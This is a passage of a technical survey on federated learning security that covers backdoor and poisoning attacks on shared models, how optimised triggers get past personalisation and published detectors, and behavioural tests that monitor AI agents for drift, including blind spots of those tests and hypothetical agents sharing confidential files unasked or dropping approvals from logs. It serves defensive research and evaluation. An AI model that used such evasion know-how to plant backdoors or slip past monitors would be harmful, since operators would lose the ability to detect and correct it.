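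Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, studied a similar compromise, using a weight c between 0 (learning alone) and 1 (full collaboration). For estimating a mean with many honest clients, minimising their upper bound on the error gives approximately

c* = s / ((1 + κ)s + D² + κΔ²)

Here s is the expected squared error from the client's own data, D is the client's distance from the honest average, and Δ² is the variance between honest clients. As before, κ limits how far the aggregation rule's output can be from the honest average. If s, D and Δ² are all 1, c* is 0.5 with perfect aggregation and 0.25 with κ = 1. For an unusual client with D = 3, c* is only 0.1 even with perfect aggregation.

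In a simulation with 600 clients, 150 of them malicious, the best value of c halved the error compared with learning alone. Some collaboration can therefore help even when a quarter of clients are malicious, though it helps the clients that differ most from the rest less.

### Whether private layers stop backdoors

Li and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work. Qin and colleagues tested four backdoor attacks on six personalised federated learning methods in 600 experiments on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. One malicious client took part in every tenth round and could change only its training data.

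FedRep kept the success rate of the strongest attack below 20% and those of the others below 10%. FedBN kept all four attacks' success rates below 20% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks tested. Ditto gave little protection on the same network, where two attacks succeeded 85% and 96% of the time, compared with 89% and 98% under plain averaging. Reducing Ditto's λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the success rate only slightly and slowed training.

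The penalty term is a likely explanation. In the one-weight example, training on the client's data pulls the model back towards 3. But clean data contain no triggers, so a change that affects only triggered inputs hardly raises the client's error, and training does little to reverse it. If the client's error has curvature h in some direction, the personal model takes on λ/(h + λ) of the attack's shift in that direction. With λ = 0.1, this is 9% when h = 1 and 91% when h = 0.01.

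FedRep's protection came from the private classifiers. The shared extractor had learned to group triggered images together, but honest clients' classifiers had never learned to link that group to the attacker's chosen class. In *FL-PLAS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by swapping parts between a clean and a backdoored digit-recognition model. With a backdoored extractor and a clean classifier, the combined model assigned 10% of triggered images to the attacker's class, about the rate expected by chance with ten digits. It assigned all of them to that class when the extractor was clean and the classifier was backdoored.

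This helps honest clients but makes detection harder. A server could attach its own clean classifier to the shared extractor and test it, but the swap suggests that this test would not reveal the backdoor.

Later studies found much weaker protection. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) tested ten personalised methods with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious. Its trigger, optimised to survive personalisation, succeeded 93–100% of the time against both FedRep and Ditto across four datasets. In *DCInject* (2026), Birhan, Wesego and colleagues found that even an ordinary image patch succeeded 92–98% of the time against FedBN. The table compares results on CIFAR-10.

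| Study | Private part | Malicious clients | Trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | classifier | 1 of 100 | strongest of four | below 20% |
| Qin and colleagues | normalisation layers | 1 of 100 | strongest of four | below 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | classifier | 90 of 100 | small visible mark | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | classifier | 90 of 100 | rare aircraft images | 47% |
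| *Lurking in the shadows* | classifier | 10 of 100 | optimised pattern | 99.4% |
| Birhan and colleagues | normalisation layers | 10 of 100 | ordinary patch | 94.9% |

The number of attackers may explain much of the difference between the two FedBN results. Birhan and colleagues had an average of one malicious client per round, ten times as many as Qin and colleagues. The two studies also used different networks and triggers. For private classifiers, the type of trigger seems to matter more than the number of attackers, since the defence withstood a simple mark from 90 malicious clients but failed against an optimised pattern from ten.

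The choice of shared layers matters too. When Zhang and colleagues shared 12 layers instead of 11, attack success rose from 11% to 37%, while ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points. FedBN's protection also depends on clients having different data. When Qin and colleagues gave all clients similar data, the clients' normalisation layers became more alike and the protection disappeared on ResNet-18.

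Clients can also try to remove a backdoor themselves. Qin and colleagues had each client reset its classifier and retrain it on local data. On a small network trained by plain averaging, this cut the success rates of two attacks from about 77% to 6% and 14%. On ResNet-18, the rates fell only to 39% and 47%. Retraining without the reset had almost no effect.

In *BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each client's personal model instead learns from the shared model's outputs and internal features, with less weight on deeper layers. This reduced the success rate of two newer attacks from 64–100% to 1–6%. Both defences can protect honest users without identifying the attackers to the server.

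### Detecting change from a client's own loss

Personalisation handles lasting differences between clients, but a client's data may also change during training. A test on the average over all clients can miss this, as with the satellite images from Africa. Jothimurugesan and colleagues therefore run the test on each client. Their algorithm, FedDrift, trains one model per cluster, and each client measures the loss of every model on its newest data. It reports a new kind of data if

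lowest loss now > lowest loss at the previous time step + δ

Suppose δ is 0.2 and two models had losses of 0.3 and 1.1 last month. If the losses are now 1.2 and 0.35, the lowest loss has risen by only 0.05, so the client switches to the second model. If they are 1.2 and 1.0, the lowest loss has risen by 0.7, so neither model fits and the client starts a new one.

Each client that reports a new kind of data first gets its own cluster. The server then looks for clusters to merge, using the distance

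D(i, j) = max(Lᵢⱼ − Lᵢᵢ, Lⱼᵢ − Lⱼⱼ, 0)

Lᵢⱼ is the loss of model i on data from cluster j. The server merges two clusters if neither model does much worse on the other cluster's data, with δ again as the limit. It repeats this check at every time step, because new models may need more training before they match.

In a test with ten clients and four versions of a digit-recognition task, FedDrift reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the best earlier method and 94.3% for a version given the correct clusters. These averages exclude the time steps when the data changed. On the satellite images, FedDrift reached 64.8%, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier method. After the 2014 shift, it moved Africa to a model first created for Oceania, then gave Africa its own model two years later.

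Merging is less reliable when clients with the same task hold very different data. *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) retested FedDrift on clothing images. FedDrift still created new models when the task changed, but failed to merge clients that had the same task because their different mixes of classes pushed the distances above the threshold.

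FedDrift can also miss slow change. *Shift Happens* (2025) distinguishes sudden shifts between neighbouring time windows from gradual drift over many windows, which is harder to detect. If a client's lowest loss rises by 0.05 per step, FedDrift with δ = 0.2 never raises an alarm, even after ten steps, when the loss has risen by 0.5. Also comparing the latest loss with that of an older window would catch this drift.

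*FedDAA* also tries to identify what kind of change has occurred. For each class, a client averages the model's outputs over its examples of that class, and the server clusters the resulting tables of averages. If a client's old and new tables fall in different clusters, *FedDAA* treats the relation between inputs and labels as changed, and the client trains only on new data. Otherwise, the client keeps using its old data too.

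For example, if a hospital admits more flu patients, its averages within each diagnosis should stay similar, but they should change if it redefines flu. On three image datasets, this method improved average accuracy by about 8 percentage points over earlier methods.

Neither method tests whether a client is malicious. A client that deliberately swaps two labels changes the relation between inputs and labels, just as a legitimate change in the label definitions would. A backdoored model has a normal loss on clean data, so FedDrift could merge it with models from honest clients.

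Some newer detectors look for unusual clients without trying to separate attacks from changes in data, so an operator would still have to find the cause. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) drops a client for any round in which its weights look anomalous, whether the cause is an attack, labelling errors or new data. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) compares models' internal representations, and clients with shifted data stood out clearly.

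### Checking data before training

*Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) presents Waffle, a method that screens clients before the first round. Each client uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns in its images and combines them into one summary image. The client then applies one of two transforms to the summary image and sends the result to the server. The Fourier transform measures fine and coarse detail across the whole image. The wavelet scattering transform measures texture at several scales, and its output changes little when an image shifts or bends slightly.

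In Waffle, the server trains a classifier on public images, some of which it has blurred or made noisy, and uses the classifier to exclude clients. The table shows Waffle's precision and recall in flagging malicious clients when they made up 40% of the total.

| Data | Wavelet precision | Wavelet recall | Fourier precision | Fourier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 96.3% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 69.1% |
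| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 92.9% | 69.1% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 40.5% | 89.7% |

Out of 100 clients, the Fourier version's result on CIFAR-100 would correspond to flagging about 36 of the 40 malicious clients and 53 of the 60 honest ones. The wavelet version is much better, but it can still leave attackers in the majority. In a test on clothing images with 90% of clients malicious, it flagged 49% of the malicious clients and no honest ones. Out of 100 clients, that would leave about 46 malicious clients and ten honest ones.

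The wavelet version had little effect on the trained model. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, malicious clients lowered accuracy only from 50.3% to 48.7%, and the wavelet version raised it to 49.6%.

Licciardi and colleagues chose blur and noise partly because sensor faults often cause them. Waffle is therefore better described as a test of image quality than of intent, and it could exclude a hospital with an old scanner. It could also miss deliberate attacks. The summaries contain no labels, so a client that mislabels good images would pass. A client that summarises clean data but trains on different data would also pass. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026) uses the same wavelet transform to cluster clients, which may suit the hospital better than exclusion.

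### Has the hospital changed its scanner?

Suppose one of ten hospitals replaces its scanner and its model updates change sharply in the same week. The timing supports the explanation that the new scanner caused the change, especially if the hospital announced the purchase in advance. But an attacker who knew the date could start poisoning updates that week. Many non-malicious changes also have no clear date, such as when a scanner slowly loses calibration.

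The operator could also compare the hospital's updates with those from other hospitals that use the new scanner. If its updates start to resemble theirs, the scanner is a plausible cause. But the first hospital to buy the scanner has no others to compare with, and an attacker who controls several clients can make their updates resemble one another.

Held-out data give more direct evidence. The hospital can set aside some of its new images, train a local model on the rest, and test both the local and shared models on the images it set aside. If the data have really changed, the local model should do better. But a client that swaps labels gets the same result, because its held-out labels are swapped too.

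A backdoored model can also pass this test. In *Lurking in the shadows*, FedRep models classified 92.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 92.3% with the optimised backdoor. The comparison is more convincing if a clinician from another hospital labels the held-out images and the operator runs the test.

A change that lasts for months is unlikely to come from a corrupted upload, but it could still come from a persistent attacker. Honest changes can also be temporary, as with seasonal illness.

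A malicious client can imitate rare honest data, so updates alone can't show whether a change comes from an attack or from a real change in the data. If a hospital replaces a scanner, it could scan the same test object on both machines, and the operator could check whether the difference between the images explains the change in the updates. Ruling out a backdoor added in the same week would still require a separate test of the model's behaviour.

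Meanwhile, the operator could keep the hospital in the federation. The server could leave the hospital's updates out of the average but keep sending it the global model, which the hospital could use as the reference for a Ditto-style personal model. Its patients would still benefit from the other hospitals' data, and the other nine hospitals would be protected from its updates, but the shared model would learn nothing about the new scanner until the checks were finished.

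## Studies that retested published detectors

Most of the results so far come from researchers who designed the detector and also chose the data, attacks and settings for testing it. Four independent groups have since retested published attacks and defences under the same conditions. They found that some of the original tests were too easy for the detector, while others gave the attacker advantages that a real attacker would rarely have.

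### Tests that are too easy

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and recorded how the researchers had tested each one.

| Choice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | about 30% |
| Clients with similar data | about 50% |
| One gradient step per round (FedSGD) instead of federated averaging | about 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels | about 40% |
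| A cross-device setting | 24% |
| Results for individual clients | 4% |

MNIST is so easy to learn that attacks barely reduce accuracy. With a fifth of clients malicious and the trimmed mean as the only defence, accuracy on MNIST fell from 98% to 96%. On CIFAR-10, it fell by as much as 50%. If a defence is tested only on MNIST, high accuracy may therefore reflect the easy task rather than the defence.

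Some shortcuts favour the attack instead. In an earlier study that used FedSGD, the same attack cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. Federated averaging needed only 50 rounds, so the attackers had much less time.

"Uneven data" can mean different things. One common method divides clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class, so clients in the same group have very similar data. A Dirichlet split varies both the mix of classes and the amount of data from client to client, which is closer to real federated data. Khan and colleagues compared the most uneven version of each on clothing images. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with the grouped split and 86% with the Dirichlet split. Under the same attack, accuracy fell to 75% and 59%, respectively.

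### Why FLDetector missed every attacker on FEMNIST

FLDetector flags clients whose updates don't match a prediction based on their past updates. Khan and colleagues retested it after adding slight noise to the images or labels. On MNIST and clothing images, it caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, it again flagged no honest clients but missed every malicious one. The results were the same with FedSGD and federated averaging.

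Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to heterogeneity. Each FEMNIST client holds one person's handwriting, so honest updates differ more from one another and a malicious update can be harder to distinguish from them. FLDetector's shared estimate of curvature could contribute to this, because it fits some honest clients better than others. Their prediction errors therefore vary more as the differences between clients grow.

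Suppose honest clients have errors between 0.9 and 1.1, and malicious clients have errors around 2, so the two groups are clearly separated. If honest errors instead range from 0.5 to 3, the malicious errors fall in the middle of that range. The scores would then probably form a single cluster, and FLDetector would remove nobody. This would match the FEMNIST result of no false positives and a false negative rate of 100%.

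Heterogeneity is a likely cause but not a proven one, because FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of ten, and Khan and colleagues used 300 clients for it instead of 100. They didn't vary heterogeneity alone for FLDetector, but they did for the trimmed mean, which also became much less effective.

They then tested an attack designed specifically against FLDetector. The table shows the results with 20% of clients malicious.

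| Data | FedSGD: honest flagged | FedSGD: malicious missed | Federated averaging: honest flagged | Federated averaging: malicious missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Clothing images | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At these rates, with 100 MNIST clients and FedSGD, the detector flagged 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. Its perfect score in the first test applied only to attackers who did not try to evade it.

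Detection errors also undermine any repair that depends on the detector. FedRecover is meant to restore a poisoned model after a detector identifies the malicious clients. On FEMNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%. When Khan and colleagues set both of the detector's error rates to 30%, FedRecover raised accuracy to only 67–70%.

### Which defences hold up across settings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested far more methods with a benchmark called FLPoison. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with data that was either similar or uneven across clients. They trained with both FedSGD and FedOpt, which in their setup is close to federated averaging, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round.

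The table shows average results for uneven data, with FedSGD first and FedOpt second in each cell. Accuracy is measured under untargeted attacks (higher is better), and attack success is measured for backdoors and other targeted attacks (lower is better). DnC is a spectral method that saves computation by checking only a random sample of the coordinates.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
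|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47% / 57% | 51% / 57% | 63% / 76% | 62% / 56% |
| MultiKrum | 46% / 47% | 46% / 72% | 44% / 55% | 9% / 8% |
| DnC | 66% / 75% | 52% / 75% | 60% / 56% | 26% / 18% |
| FLAME | 55% / 71% | 52% / 68% | 30% / 40% | 18% / 20% |
| FLTrust | 88% / 91% | 69% / 71% | 20% / 14% | 46% / 45% |

FLTrust was the only one of these detectors that withstood untargeted attacks in every setting. Its accuracy fell by at most about seven percentage points when the data became uneven. But the server's trusted examples came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the best case for FLTrust. Even then, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost half the time.

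MultiKrum kept the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 below 10% in all four settings, but it was no better than plain averaging against untargeted attacks when MNIST data was split unevenly across clients. FLAME was the most consistent against targeted attacks. When clients held similar data, it kept the success rate of targeted attacks between 6% and 21%, and accuracy under untargeted attacks between 75% and 94%. It did worse on both measures when the data was uneven.

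The training algorithm also affected the results. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, switching from FedSGD to FedOpt raised MultiKrum's accuracy from 46% to 72% and DnC's from 52% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FedOpt's multiple local steps smooth out small deviations and make large ones stand out. They found no such pattern for targeted attacks.

None of these defences did well against both kinds of attack in every setting. The benchmark measures the final model rather than which clients the server flagged, so it is better evidence about protection than about detection.

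### When a round has one attacker or none

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured which updates the server flagged and let the server pick clients at random. On CIFAR-10, ten of the 100 clients were malicious and ten clients took part in each round. About a third of rounds would therefore contain no attacker, and the rest would contain about 1.5 attackers on average. FEMNIST had 3,550 clients, with 30 in each round.

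The table shows five of the six anomaly detectors tested. Precision and recall are for a backdoor with a fixed visual trigger, in rounds with at least one malicious client. The last column is the false positive rate in rounds with no malicious clients. BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless task in the shared model and uses it to test each client's model for a backdoor. DeepSight groups clients by what it infers about their training data from their models.

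| Detector | CIFAR-10 precision | CIFAR-10 recall | FEMNIST precision | FEMNIST recall | False positives, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 83% | 83% | 26% | 26% | 0% |
| FLDetector | 40% | 20% | 11% | 21% | 5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 11% | 67% | 30% | 43% | 99% |
| DeepSight | 7% | 10% | 58% | 94% | 26% |
| FLAME | 4% | 12% | 14% | 69% | 39% |

MultiKrum looks best on CIFAR-10, but the server gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would have to guess. Its false positive rate is perfect because it removes no updates when that number is zero.

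BackdoorIndicator's recall also overstates how well it works, because recall doesn't count false positives. Against three of the other backdoors on CIFAR-10, the detector caught more than 99% of malicious updates but flagged almost every honest client in rounds without an attack.

FLAME and DeepSight had lower precision on CIFAR-10 than flagging clients at random, which would give about 15%. FLAME's figures imply that it removed about four honest clients per round and kept most of the malicious ones, which would raise the malicious share of the averaged updates from about 15% to 23%. This probably helps explain why the backdoor succeeded 84% of the time with FLAME and only 58% with plain averaging.

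FLAME had done much better on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the attackers took part together in every round. A clustering method can separate several similar attackers from the rest, but a lone attacker among ten varied clients forms no group, and an honest client may be the clearest outlier.

The detectors' ranking also changed with the dataset. DeepSight was one of the worst on CIFAR-10 and the best on FEMNIST, while MultiKrum's precision fell from 83% to 26%. An operator who chose a detector based on one dataset could easily choose the wrong one for the other.

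FLDetector had exactly 40% precision and 20% recall against each of the five backdoors on CIFAR-10. The identical figures suggest that its decisions hardly depended on the attack. It also had little history for each client, because each took part in only about one round in ten.

MultiKrum caught 82% of malicious updates from IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, yet the final attack success rate was still 100%. The missed updates may have been enough to implant the backdoor. But Dao and colleagues also found that such triggers could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began, and filtering updates cannot prevent that part of the attack.

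### Attacks that look stronger than they are

Dao and colleagues, whose paper and benchmark are both called *BackFed*, also checked the code behind published attacks. Most of it added the trigger after the program had rescaled the image, although a real attacker would have to change the original image. The code for an attack called A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Another project's copy of the DeepSight defence was faulty, so its attack appeared to evade DeepSight. A third used the same data to train and test its backdoor. The abstract of the version of *BackFed* accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, again reports that bugs in official code inflated the results of several attacks.

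Other attacks depended on when the malicious clients took part. In one, each malicious client plants a different piece of the trigger. In the original experiments, these clients took part together at regular intervals. When Dao and colleagues chose clients at random, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST. A simple trigger shared by all the attackers succeeded 58% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 65% on FEMNIST.

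Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, studied such assumptions with a framework called TFLlib. They compared six backdoor attacks under ideal and practical conditions, using image, text and tabular data. The practical version had 100 clients, 1–10% of them malicious, and ten randomly chosen clients took part in each round. Clients had uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections, and attackers could not enlarge their updates.

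Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions their success varied widely between datasets and rounds. More malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger. On a set of shopping records, one attack did well at only one proportion of malicious clients, and the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same proportion, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still remained strong on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets.

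These experiments used plain averaging with no detector. They also changed several conditions at once, so they don't show which one weakened the attacks most.

Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 clients each round, about 70 would have to be malicious for a round to contain at least four attackers 99% of the time. This is a good argument against experiments that place four attackers in every round.

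The second calculation is less convincing. It puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but that is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. If the attacker controls ten clients and needs only one of them to be picked in each round, the chance is about 13%.

Khan and colleagues tested a much larger system, with about 300,000 Stack Overflow users as clients and 50 of them taking part in each of 1,500 rounds. An untargeted attack seriously damaged plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious, but an attacker would need to control about 60,000 devices to reach that share. A small malicious share had no measurable effect. They give the limit for this as 5% in one passage and 2% in another, so it is safer to rely on the lower figure, which is still about 6,000 devices.

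This result may not hold for other data or attacks. Khan and colleagues note that earlier work on three other datasets found some damage even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious. The Stack Overflow test didn't include backdoors. In Dao and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, with 83,293 clients, 10% of them malicious, a backdoor succeeded more than 95% of the time and was still working 200 rounds after the attack ended.

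### Why the two errors don't cancel out

Easy tests make detectors' error rates look lower than they are, while idealised attackers make federated learning look more vulnerable by exaggerating the damage from undetected attacks. These errors don't cancel out because they affect different quantities.

Testing against unrealistic attackers can make a detector look better than it is. An attacker who enlarges an update to replace the whole model in one round does a lot of damage but is easy to spot. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clipping large updates cut this attack's success rate from 99% to zero. Against attackers who sent ordinary-sized updates whenever the server picked them, clipping cut the success rate only from 58% to 49%. Krum worked better against the ordinary-sized updates, which succeeded 5% of the time, than against the enlarged ones, which succeeded 76% of the time.

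When attackers are rare, a detector also discards more honest updates for each malicious one it catches, as in the earlier example of 1,000 phones. If one of 100 clients is malicious, the server receives about 99 honest updates for each malicious one. At FLAME's false positive rate of 39%, the server would discard about 39 honest updates and might still miss the malicious one.

For a phone keyboard with millions of users, tests that exaggerate attacks are probably the more serious problem, because the operator could adopt a detector that discards unusual users' updates to stop an attack few people could carry out. Tests that overstate a detector's performance are more worrying for a group of ten hospitals, because the limits that weakened attacks in the phone-like tests offer much less protection when a compromised member can act in every round.

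### What a credible test should report

A test of a detector should report at least the following:

- The false positive and false negative rates, with the number of clients behind them, and the false positive rate when nobody attacks. If the detector needs to know how many clients are malicious, the test should include wrong guesses.
- Accuracy with the detector running and no attackers. When Dao and colleagues trained models this way, plain averaging reached 74.8% and FoolsGold only 10.2%.
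- Results for individual clients and classes, including the honest clients that the detector flags most often. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training examples from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, but the average across classes was only 27%.
- The average attack success over the last part of training and how much it varied. Chen and colleagues use the last 10% of rounds because a single final figure can catch an unstable attack at its peak. Separate training runs are needed as well, since variation within one run doesn't show whether another would give the same result.
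- Ordinary accuracy alongside attack success. In one of Zhang and colleagues' MNIST settings, FoolsGold cut average attack success from 76% to 36%, but the model's ordinary accuracy was only 25%. A combined score can hide such failures.
- The trigger's success on a model that nobody has poisoned.
- The number of clients, the malicious share, how the server picks clients, how the researchers divided the data and which training algorithm they used. At least one dataset should have natural divisions between clients, such as different writers.
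- The result of an attack by someone who knows how the detector works, as well as the results of standard attacks.
- Computing time and storage. DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to store the client updates from 1,000 rounds on MNIST, and a larger model or more clients would need far more.

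## Behavioural tests of agents that change over time

The detectors in those retests examine the updates or models that clients send to a server. An agent can also change in ways that never reach the server, for example through a new memory, a different tool or a private adapter. An operator can look for these changes by giving the agent the same tasks at different times and comparing what it does.

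### Building a behavioural profile

A behavioural profile is a set of measurements of an agent's answers or actions on fixed probe tasks. For a purchasing agent, the probes might be invoices with known problems, and the operator might record whether the agent pays, refuses or asks a person. For written answers, the operator can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

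Each probe has to run several times, partly because the model samples words at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the underlying word probabilities also vary between identical requests, because other users' requests in the same batch affect the calculation and successive requests may go to different processors.

Probing can also change an agent that remembers its conversations. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the agent's current context, probing the copy and then discarding it.

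A simple model separates the sources of variation. Let y be one measurement of agent i at time t:

y = μ + aᵢ + bₜ + cᵢₜ + e

Here μ is the fleet's average and aᵢ is the agent's lasting difference from it. The term bₜ is a change that affects the whole fleet, such as a new base model, while cᵢₜ is a change in this agent alone. The last term, e, is the noise between repeated runs. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

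Var(y) = σₐ² + σ_b² + σ_c² + σₑ²

Averaging R runs reduces the noise variance to σₑ²/R but leaves the other three terms unchanged. Subtracting an agent's earlier profile from its current one cancels aᵢ, which removes intended differences between users but also any fault already present in the earlier profile. The individual change cᵢₜ may be something the user asked for, so the operator needs a record of requested changes to interpret it.

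### Unusual but stable, typical but changed

Suppose a company runs a fleet of purchasing agents and measures, in each of two months, how often each agent pays a doubtful invoice without asking a person. Each profile comes from running the agent ten times on each of 20 invoices, for a total of 200 runs. The fleet average is 20% in both months, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between agents.

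| Agent | January | June | Change | Standard error of the change | June difference from fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 61% | +1 point | 4.9 points | +41 points |
| B | 5% | 21% | +16 points | 3.3 points | +1 point |

Agent A is about four standard deviations from the fleet average, possibly because its owner gave it more authority, but its change is well within the noise. Agent B looks typical in June, but its change is almost five times the standard error. A detector that compared agents only with the fleet would flag A and miss B, while one that compared each agent only with its own past would flag B and not A.

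The operator needs both comparisons to interpret B's change. If a model update had raised the whole fleet by 15 points between January and June, only about one point of the change would be specific to B.

### A two-sample test, step by step

An average can miss a change in the mix of answers. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares whole distributions. It needs a kernel k, which is a function that measures the similarity of two answers:

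MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

The answers y and y′ come from the old version of the agent, and z and z′ come from the new one. The MMD is large when answers from the same version resemble each other more than answers from different versions do.

Suppose a probe is a request for an agent to share a confidential file. In January, the agent asks the owner first in all four runs. In June, it asks first in one run and shares the file immediately in the other three. Let k be 1 if two actions match and 0 otherwise.

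1. The operator compares runs from the same month. All pairs of January runs match, giving 1. Three of the six pairs of June runs match, giving 0.5.
2. The operator compares runs from different months. Four of the 16 pairs match, giving 0.25. The MMD is therefore 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.
3. A permutation test pools the eight runs and divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. If the agent hasn't changed, the month labels are arbitrary and the real division should look like the others.
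4. Ten of the 70 divisions give an MMD of at least 1, so the p-value is 10/70, or 0.14.

Four runs per month are too few for the drop from 100% to 25% to be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight runs per month and the same proportions, the p-value falls to about 0.007. For larger samples, a program tries a random selection of divisions instead of all of them. A low p-value is evidence that behaviour has changed, but not that the change is large or harmful.

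In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to check whether companies were serving the Llama models they advertised. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or word fragment). They compared each service's answers with those from the weights Meta had released, and 11 of the 31 services differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

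In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included compressing the weights and adding a watermark to the text. The test also detected that a model had been fine-tuned on code when the prompts asked it to continue Wikipedia text, so the prompts don't always have to match the subject of the change.

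However, the MMD can miss some changes in behaviour, depending on the kernel. Suppose the old version of an agent writes two-word reports, "approved, logged" half the time and "rejected, skipped" the other half. The new version writes "approved, skipped" and "rejected, logged" equally often. Each word is as common in each position as before, so the MMD with Gao and colleagues' kernel is zero, even though the agent now leaves its approvals out of the log.

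### Cheaper and more sensitive successors

The same test performed less well in a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where its power against compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. Running copies of the same model on different software also produced large distances between them. An operator who changes that software could therefore mistake the change for drift in every agent.

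Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues test a model's log probabilities instead of its text. They send the model a single letter, "x", and record the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They repeat this ten times for each version, average each token's results, and run a permutation test on the differences between versions. On 290 slightly altered models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimate that hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with the older one.

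Two limits on detection matter for personalised agents. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Every method also had difficulty detecting small LoRA updates.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output text. They look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give two different first tokens. If the scores of the two tokens differ by g and the temperature (which controls randomness) is T, the model chooses the first with probability

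1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At T = 0.01, increasing g from 0 to 0.01 raises this probability from 50% to 73%. If g starts at 1, the same increase has no visible effect. The choice of prompt therefore largely determines how small a change the operator can detect. To find suitable prompts, the researchers send each candidate three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only text.

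But a sensitive probe may detect a change that has no effect on users, such as a change in how an agent breaks a tie on a meaningless prompt. These probes work best as a first check that takes little compute. When one detects a change, the operator can run realistic tasks.

Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.05, 52 independent weekly tests would produce at least one false alarm for 93% of unchanged agents. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Stability Monitor, which combines evidence from successive tests before it declares a change. The system builds each profile from 800 short requests and compares it with a fixed baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline could affect every later comparison.

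Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, compressed weights and new serving software at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In one live case, the provider confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed, so a correct alarm can occur even when nobody has changed the model.

Leshin and colleagues also compare each provider with all the others that serve the same model, dividing its distance from the pooled answers by the median distance across providers. A score of 2 therefore means twice the median distance. This is close to a fleet comparison, but a change that affects all providers equally would leave the scores about the same.

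### Replacing the model behind an agent

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, studied what happens when an operator replaces an agent's language model but keeps the agent's role description, memories and rules. They count a difference as drift only if it exceeds replication variance, the variation between separate sessions of the same agent.

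Their protocol runs each model in four conditions:

- **Baseline:** the model with the agent's role description and memories.
- **Reload:** the same setup in a new session, which measures replication variance.
- **Naked:** the model without the role description or memories, but with the task's own rules.
- **Anchored:** the baseline with an added reminder that the agent's identity and values haven't changed.

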